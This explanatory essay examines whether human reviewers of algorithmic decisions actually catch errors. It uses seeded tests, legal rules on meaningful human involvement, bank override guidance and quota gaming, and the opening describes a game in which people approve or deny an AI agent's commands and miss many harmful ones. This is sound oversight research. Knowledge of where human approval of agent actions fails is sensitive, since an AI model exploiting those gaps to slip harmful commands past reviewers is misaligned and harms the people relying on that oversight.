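People catch many more errors when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game whose players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. In more than 40,000 plays, players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but approved one harmful command with a familiar name 64.7% of the time. Some players caught threats by blocking nearly everything, and the game's author warns that threats are far rarer in real work. An office that announced a "test week" and filled it with errors would probably also overestimate how well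 its reviewers normally catch them.

If the benefits office's caseworkers caught 13.6% of errors, they would have a 48% chance of catching none in a month with five errors. The month's intervention rate could therefore easily be zero, if they also stopped no correct recommendations.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors. Many use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system then shows whether it added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. This lets airports test screeners without anyone carrying a real weapon through security.

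In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual.

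Scores with a reliability of 0.7 required 93 tests per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth, because by then most screeners caught nearly everything and their scores differed less. They may have become better at the job or may have seen the same images before, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Averaged over the four years, a reliability of 0.8 required 214 tests. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), also recommended pooling results and using a large, representative library of threat items.

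Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score. This is good evidence that seeds can measure a real skill.

But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a screener who finds 90% of projected weapons will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. The benefits office should similarly use its result to compare teams or months, and be more cautious about the exact percentage.

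Seeds can also show when reviewers need a break. A newsletter from the research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of TIP data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. A benefits office could compare the share of seeds that reviewers catch after 40 approvals with the share they catch first thing in the morning.

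### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault can act as an unplanned test. In August 2016 Allegheny County in the United States gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether a call needs an investigation. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

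For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did, using data on 11,802 calls.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they investigated, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. This outcome came from a later visit by a social worker, so it supports the hotline staff's judgement independently of the recalculated score.

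The staff seem to have used the scores without following them blindly. They followed the wrong scores less often, but so would people who ignored the tool altogether and relied on other evidence of risk. The tool did influence the staff, because among calls that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

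The 57% doesn't mean that staff missed 57% of the errors. Many scores were only slightly wrong, and a family just below the mandatory threshold may well need an investigation. The fault also didn't occur at random across calls, so the affected families may have differed in other ways.

The hotline staff also had advantages that many reviewers lack, since they could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. A benefits office could check this by comparing how often caseworkers hired before and after its own tool was introduced catch similar seeded errors.

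### Whether an intervention stands

A caseworker can catch an error and still fail to prevent it if a supervisor restores the AI's recommendation. To test for this, when a caseworker stops a seeded error, such as a wrongful refusal, the office can send the file to a supervisor who doesn't know the error was planted. The office then records whether the supervisor upholds the correction and how long that takes.

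Suppose caseworkers stop 40 of 60 planted errors and supervisors reinstate 30 of those 40. The caseworkers' catch rate is 67%, but only ten errors, or 17%, stay corrected. In ordinary work, these caseworkers would have a healthy intervention rate even though most of the errors they stopped went ahead.

If caseworkers catch too few seeded errors for this test, the office can point one out to a caseworker and ask her to deal with it as she normally would. The result shows whether she can act on an error she knows about, but it may overstate how often she would do so unprompted, when objecting might take up her time or annoy her supervisor.

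The office should also send supervisors a few unjustified interventions, in which a caseworker who knows about the test stops a correct recommendation. A supervisor who upholds these as readily as the justified ones isn't checking either kind.

A reviewer who needs approval to intervene can still have authority. At the Allegheny hotline, staff and their supervisors decided not to investigate about a third of the calls marked as mandatory. The written rule won't show how supervisors apply it, so the office has to observe what happens to justified interventions. It can also do this with real files, by tracking any intervention that blind re-review found correct until the decision letter goes out.

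### Staff who recognise the seeds

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors by flaws that real errors don't have. Airports have this problem. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners look for these flaws, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, their scores will be too high and they may miss a real bomb.

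The flaws seem to matter less than their number suggests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. The screeners found items more easily when they lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag, but not when they seemed to pass through other items. The researchers estimate that removing the odd angles would raise the share of missed items at the airport only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover unrealistic scenarios, so the full effect could be larger.

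An office can make realistic seeds more easily than an airport can, because it can copy a whole file and change one figure. But details such as an old form, a case number out of sequence or a reference to last year's rent could reveal a seed. Caseworkers also talk to each other, so the office should use each seed only a few times. If caseworkers catch subtle seeds far more often than similar errors in real files, they have probably learned to recognise the seeds.

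### Rarity and trust

Seeds also make errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If the office adds 60 seeds to a month with ten real errors, it makes errors seven times as common. The measured catch rate may then be higher than the rate in an ordinary month.

Even so, errors would make up only 0.7% of the files. Airports typically project items onto 1% to 4% of bags, partly to keep screeners alert by giving them something to find. If the office keeps adding seeds, the catch rate it measures will reflect the conditions its caseworkers work in, but the rate may change if it stops.

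Frequent tests with instant feedback also have a drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe as soon as they learn that the system didn't add a threat. They therefore recommend continuing covert tests. The benefits office can reduce the risk by discussing seeds at the end of the day, so that a caseworker who stops a file doesn't immediately learn whether it was a test.

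Staff may also feel that managers are setting traps for them. The office can tell them that it uses seeds, and why, without revealing when. The screeners in the airport study knew that TIP was measuring them, and their results still predicted how they did in covert tests. Telling staff may make them more careful, but the extra care also benefits applicants if the seeds continue.

Punishing caseworkers for their results would be harder to justify. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, but that takes far more data than a small office has. With 60 seeds a month shared among three caseworkers, each would need almost 11 months to reach the 214 tests that gave a reliability of 0.8 at the airport. The office should therefore use the results to decide whether caseworkers need more time, documents or training, and it should publish the supervisors' results alongside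 the caseworkers'.

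## How regulators and managers use the rate

A benefits office that tells applicants a person decides their claims may be legally bound by that statement. European data protection law treats decisions made without meaningful human involvement differently, and if reviewers approve 10,000 AI outputs without intervening, a regulator or court could question whether they were meaningfully involved.

### When a review counts as human

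Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities treat this as a ban rather than just a right to object, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

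Granting or refusing a housing benefit has a legal effect, so the office's decisions fall under Article 22 if no person takes a real part in them. People who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent, so the office would probably need a law that authorises automated decisions.

The authorities drafted joint guidelines in 2017 under which an organisation cannot avoid the ban by paying somebody to click "approve". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles as an example of fabricated human involvement. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) supported this position when the authorities consulted on the draft.

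Under the guidelines, a review counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats these conditions and the guidelines' advice to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people). Such an assessment describes the review process but need not include how often caseworkers changed a decision.

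The final guidelines also describe someone who routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result". On a literal reading, the benefits office would fail, because its caseworkers influenced none of the 10,000 results. But a careful caseworker with a reliable system would also leave the results unchanged. A fairer test is whether she would have changed a wrong recommendation. The office can't prove that she would have with an intervention rate of zero, but it could with the results of seeded errors.

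### The SCHUFA and Uber rulings

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a person a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. How often people depart from an automated output can therefore matter in law, although the Court set no percentage.

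The German court's finding concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still weigh the other applications carefully, so its override rate across all applications could seem acceptable. At the benefits office, the corresponding figure is the share of recommended refusals that caseworkers approved, which was 100%.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined human review more directly in April 2023. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had closed their accounts. Uber said that its specialists had investigated before deciding, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers never got a chance to speak to them.

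The appeal court reached this conclusion without an intervention rate. A rate might have helped Uber's case, since the human review would have been hard to dismiss as symbolic if records showed that staff had cleared many of the drivers the software flagged. But after this ruling, even organisations with a respectable rate may have to show who the reviewers were and what they examined.

### Rules in Britain, the Netherlands and California

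Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with new rules. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement further in regulations.

The Act also permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It sets tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A British benefits office would therefore have less reason than an Irish one to pretend that its caseworkers review every file, unless the files contain medical evidence.

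In its guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why, as a check on whether the review is meaningful. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement alone does not make the decisions solely automated, but the organisation needs other evidence that the reviews were genuine.

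In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance on meaningful human intervention. It grouped its questions under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. An organisation that works through them has to consider the reviewer's time and interface as well as her formal powers. The questions are meant to help organisations design a review, and they do not specify what share of decisions a reviewer must change.

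California's privacy agency defines human involvement in its binding regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The definition doesn't require the business to count overrides, and a reviewer who meets the conditions counts as involved even if they always agree with the output.

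### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Following an amendment, the duties for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Three of the Act's articles matter most for the intervention rate.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and those logs must include who verified each result. A benefits system's log would have to support monitoring, but the Act doesn't expressly require an entry each time a caseworker disagrees with the system.

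Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risks and the context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, but two people must separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for some uses by police and border authorities.

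The EDPS calls such double checks the "four-eyes principle" and notes that they are less prone to bias if neither reviewer knows the other's decision.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, in this case the benefits office. The office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act sets no intervention rate, so the office could meet these duties with a rate of 0% or 5%.

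The main texts differ in the records they call for:

| Text | What it requires of the review | Records |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Authority, competence and all relevant data | The degree and stage of human involvement |
| ICO guidance on AI | Genuine assessment of outputs | How often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why |
| California's regulations | Knowledge, analysis and authority | No override count in the definition |
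| AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | Automatic event logs |

None of them sets a minimum or maximum intervention rate, so an organisation that claims to have met a "legal minimum" of 2% or 5% took the figure from another source.

### How bank supervisors treat overrides

Bank supervisors have mostly worried about high override rates, as the OCC (1997) did when it announced its bulletin on credit scoring. Frequent overrides can also conceal discrimination, if staff make exceptions for some applicants and not others. According to an undated answer on the advice site BankersOnline, the "word on the street" was that OCC examiners looked more closely at lenders that overrode more than 10% of scores, though the examination procedures contained no such rule.

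According to SR 11-7, joint guidance from the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve, staff will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse the output of almost any model, and each override suggests that the model has some limitation. The guidance told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. If the rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved results, the model often needed revision. Good overrides therefore gave a bank reason to improve the model, and a successful improvement would make those overrides unnecessary.

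The guidance had no similar instruction for a rate near zero, but it discussed a related problem. Banks sometimes compare a model's estimates with those of a second model, called a benchmark. A match counts in the model's favour, but the OCC warned banks against taking too much comfort from it. The same caution applies when a caseworker agrees with a system whose answer she has already seen.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance does not mention overrides. It recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and have it challenged by objective experts who have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These methods give better evidence of accuracy than an override rate, but a bank could follow the guidance without knowing how often its staff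 overrule a model.

Banks also face less pressure to follow the guidance, because supervisors will not criticise them merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring on the same day. The agencies plan to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

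European rules are more detailed. *Human Judgement*, a wiki page in the Open Risk Manual on rules for banks that use their own credit risk models, says banks should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act if staff exceed it. Banks should also record each override's size, reason and date, and who made and approved it, and compare the model's performance before and after overrides. Bahrain's central bank similarly requires banks to "identify overrides and separately track their performance".

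When staff override a borrower's estimated risk, the European rules let them raise it as far as they like but require the bank to limit how far they can lower it, because an estimate that is too low could leave the bank with too little capital. The benefits office could similarly let one caseworker turn a recommended refusal into an award, but ask for a second opinion before she turns a recommended award into a refusal.

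An override can also be in the right direction but too large. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017) cover models that estimate the probability of default. Suppose a model estimates this probability at 4% for a group of borrowers, staff lower it to 2%, and 3% default. The staff were right to lower the estimate, but they lowered it too far. A question published by the EBA describes this pattern as a distortion, and the EBA answered that banks must take overrides into account when they match their estimates to actual default rates.

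Banks can make such comparisons because borrowers eventually repay or default, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### A minimum rate as a target

*Override Rate Analysis*, an unsigned guide for practitioners, treats an intervention rate that stays below 2–5% as a possible sign of automation bias, and one that stays above 20–30% as a sign that the system may be performing badly. It recommends alerts for both, which a manager worried about rubber-stamping could use instead of requiring a minimum number of interventions. The guide carries little authority, but it bases the expected range on the system's documented accuracy and the kind of decision, which is better than applying one range everywhere.

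An alert only prompts a manager to investigate, whereas a target gives staff a number to reach. The right number depends on how many errors the system makes. Suppose the benefits office requires its caseworkers to intervene in 2% of files, or 200 a month. If the system makes ten errors a month and caseworkers catch every one, they must still intervene on 190 correct recommendations to meet the target. If it makes 1,000 errors, they can meet the target and still let 800 through.

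Caseworkers could also meet the quota without checking anything, by adding a comma to a letter or returning a file for a document they don't need. The office could respond by counting only changes to the amount or the outcome. But then a caseworker who is short of her target near the end of the month has a reason to change an award that was probably right. Unlike an added comma, that change could harm the claimant, who might lose money needed for rent.

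Managers can look for signs of this behaviour. Interventions may bunch in the last days of the month, or several caseworkers may finish just above the target. Blind re-review may find that most of the interventions changed nothing important.

A quota also makes the rate unreliable as a warning. In the earlier example, an update adds 90 errors a month, and managers could notice the change because caseworkers make 54 extra interventions. With a quota, caseworkers could offset these by making 54 fewer trivial edits, and the rate would stay at 2%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control.

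Speed targets can do at least as much damage as intervention quotas. The EDPS describes how Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many were issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review. Removing a speed target may therefore improve review more than adding an intervention quota.

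### Overrides that make decisions worse

A quota assumes that more interventions mean better decisions. This holds only if reviewers stop enough errors to outweigh the correct outputs they spoil. If every intervention on a wrong output puts it right, and every intervention on a correct one makes it wrong, then review reduces the number of wrong decisions when

q·d·a > (1 − q)·f

In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations with 200 errors, caseworkers made 224 interventions, 126 on wrong recommendations and 98 on correct ones. Their override accuracy, the share of interventions that were justified, was about 56%. If all 98 unjustified interventions had produced wrong decisions, review would have reduced wrong decisions by only 28.

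A more accurate system makes this harder. If 0.1% of recommendations are wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, their false-alarm rate must stay below about 0.06%, or six files in 10,000. The condition is too strict when an unjustified intervention causes only a short delay. It is also too simple when some errors matter more than others. For example, preventing one eviction may be worth delaying several payments.

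In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial, and the judge deciding on bail may overrule its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether these overrides improve decisions. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how well the algorithm would have done alone.

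About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The more successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

Judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as the harm that detention would do to a defendant's children, so the result doesn't show that 90% of them were bad at their jobs. But if they were aiming for accuracy, a rule requiring every judge to override more often would probably have increased mistakes. Courts would gain more by learning what the successful judges did, or by giving the algorithm the information those judges used.

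Doctors rightly dismiss many hospital warnings about prescriptions, which shows why the reasons for overrides matter. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) compared different kinds of warning in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors had dismissed 52.6% of the 157,483 warnings in the study, and experts judged a sample of these dismissals.

| Kind of warning | Share dismissed | Share of dismissals judged appropriate |
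|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed allergy warnings about as often as warnings about doses for patients with weak kidneys, but they were usually right to dismiss the allergy warnings and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. If a hospital set one target for how often doctors could dismiss either kind, it would either force them to obey needless allergy warnings or let them ignore important kidney warnings. It would do better to remove the allergy warnings that doctors rightly dismiss and find out why they dismiss the kidney warnings.

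Inappropriate dismissals of medication warnings seem to harm patients more often than appropriate ones. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 dismissed warnings and judged 81.6% of the dismissals appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate dismissals, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, and reviewers may be quicker to call a dismissal inappropriate when they can see how dangerous it was. Even so, the sixfold difference suggests that hospitals should track which warnings doctors wrongly dismiss, as well as how many they dismiss.

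The benefits office has no overrides to judge yet. If its caseworkers start intervening, it can include those files in its blind re-review and report the share of interventions that were justified. Reporting this share would discourage the unjustified edits that a quota encourages. But the share shouldn't become a target by itself, because a caseworker could score 100% by intervening once a month in the most obvious case.

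### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools, and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because they promise human oversight.

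The benefits office could mislead a parliamentary committee without intending to. Its director might tell the committee that a caseworker approves every decision, and that caseworkers found nothing to correct in 10,000 cases. These statements make the system sound safe and accurate, so the committee might stop asking for an error rate. But if the caseworkers had only two minutes for each file, neither statement would be evidence of safety or accuracy.

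The EDPS describes a similar pattern with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. By its account, the providers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. The EDPS argues in its briefing that organisations may skip proper testing if they expect people to catch errors, and that human oversight should not compensate for a defective system.

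Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify doing so and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it. An agency could not cite the presence of staff as a safeguard unless it could show that they catch errors.

The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. Staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline compensated for many of the tool's wrong scores, and one judge in ten improved on the bail algorithm. These results weaken any claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but they also support Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have told from a job description which hotline workers or judges would do well.

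Johann Laux, a legal scholar, offers another reply. He accepts that reviewers are fallible and proposes designing institutions around that, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". As the EDPS summarises his proposal, organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions, keep each body's powers narrow, let people go to court, and publish how they tested the oversight. Much of this overlaps with Green's plan. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Laux hopes to make human oversight trustworthy and Green wants governments to stop relying on it until they have shown that it works.

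A third reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. An applicant may want to explain why her payslips look odd, and to have someone who is accountable for the decision. These are good reasons to let her speak to a caseworker, but they do little to justify a review step where caseworkers never meet applicants and click through recommendations quickly.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that rules require a "demonstrated ability to override the system" rather than just the presence of a reviewer. This would expose offices whose software or supervisors block every change. But reviewers must also be able to tell when to override, which is why the article also calls for regular practice without AI. A sensible version of the rule would require the benefits office to show in a test that overrides work and to measure the share of wrongful refusals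 its reviewers catch.

### Moving the gate or removing it

A manager who finds that a gate catches few errors does not have to choose between a quota and doing nothing. The benefits office could check fewer files properly. Its three caseworkers have time for 90 full checks a day. Suppose that the month's errors are the 30 wrong refusals and 143 other wrong decisions estimated earlier, and that a full check finds 70% of errors, which caseworkers then correct. The choice of files makes a large difference:

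| Files checked fully each day | Wrong refusals caught per month | Other errors caught per month | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 chosen at random | 4 of 30 | 18 of 143 | 18 |
| All 25 refusals and 65 others | 21 of 30 | 14 of 143 | 18 |
| All 25 refusals only | 21 of 30 | 0 of 143 | 5 |

If the office checked all the refusals and a sample of the other files, it would catch 17 more wrong refusals but four fewer errors of other kinds, with the same amount of work. The remaining 410 files a day would go out without a human check, as they in effect do now, but the office would no longer count them as reviewed.

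Managers can also move a gate to a different point in the process. The accounts department could stop asking staff to approve routine payments and instead have someone phone the supplier whenever its bank details change. One proper check at that point would protect every later payment to that account. The department's intervention rate might fall, because most of its edits concerned amounts, even as its protection against its costliest mistake improved.

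The EDPS points out that organisations usually review a sample of decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already be done. The office can avoid this by holding the 65 sampled files until someone has checked them. It can protect people whose files are not in the sample only by using what it learns from the sampled files. The EDPS also recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and telling the public how the sampling works.

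The third option is to stop claiming that caseworkers review the decisions. The office would tell applicants that a program decides their case, explain how to challenge the result, and move caseworkers from approving files to hearing appeals. Applicants who know that nobody has read their payslips have more reason to check the decision themselves. The office could also no longer blame caseworkers for errors they had no time to find. Anthropic made a similar choice when it replaced many of its users' approvals with an automated check.

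Removing the person who approves each case requires a legal basis. German social law, for example, allows authorities to issue fully automated decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. From December 2027, the AI Act would still require a benefits office to provide human oversight of the system, but the office could monitor the system and sample files instead of approving each one. Some laws forbid removing the person. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any health insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

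Withdrawing the claim doesn't correct any errors either. If the benefits system makes 173 wrong decisions a month, it will keep making them after the office changes its letters, and many of the people affected will not appeal. Withdrawing the claim makes sense for renewals if blind re-review finds almost no errors among them. If the error rate were 0.1% and caseworkers caught one error in ten at a glance, spending two minutes approving each of 9,500 files would take about 317 hours a month and prevent roughly one wrong decision.

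The office should still require a human check before a refusal goes out, because 6% of refusals were wrong and a full check would catch most of the errors. It should give caseworkers the 12 minutes a full check takes. It can then publish two figures instead of one: the intervention rate for the 500 refusals that people checked, and the number of other decisions that went out without a check.
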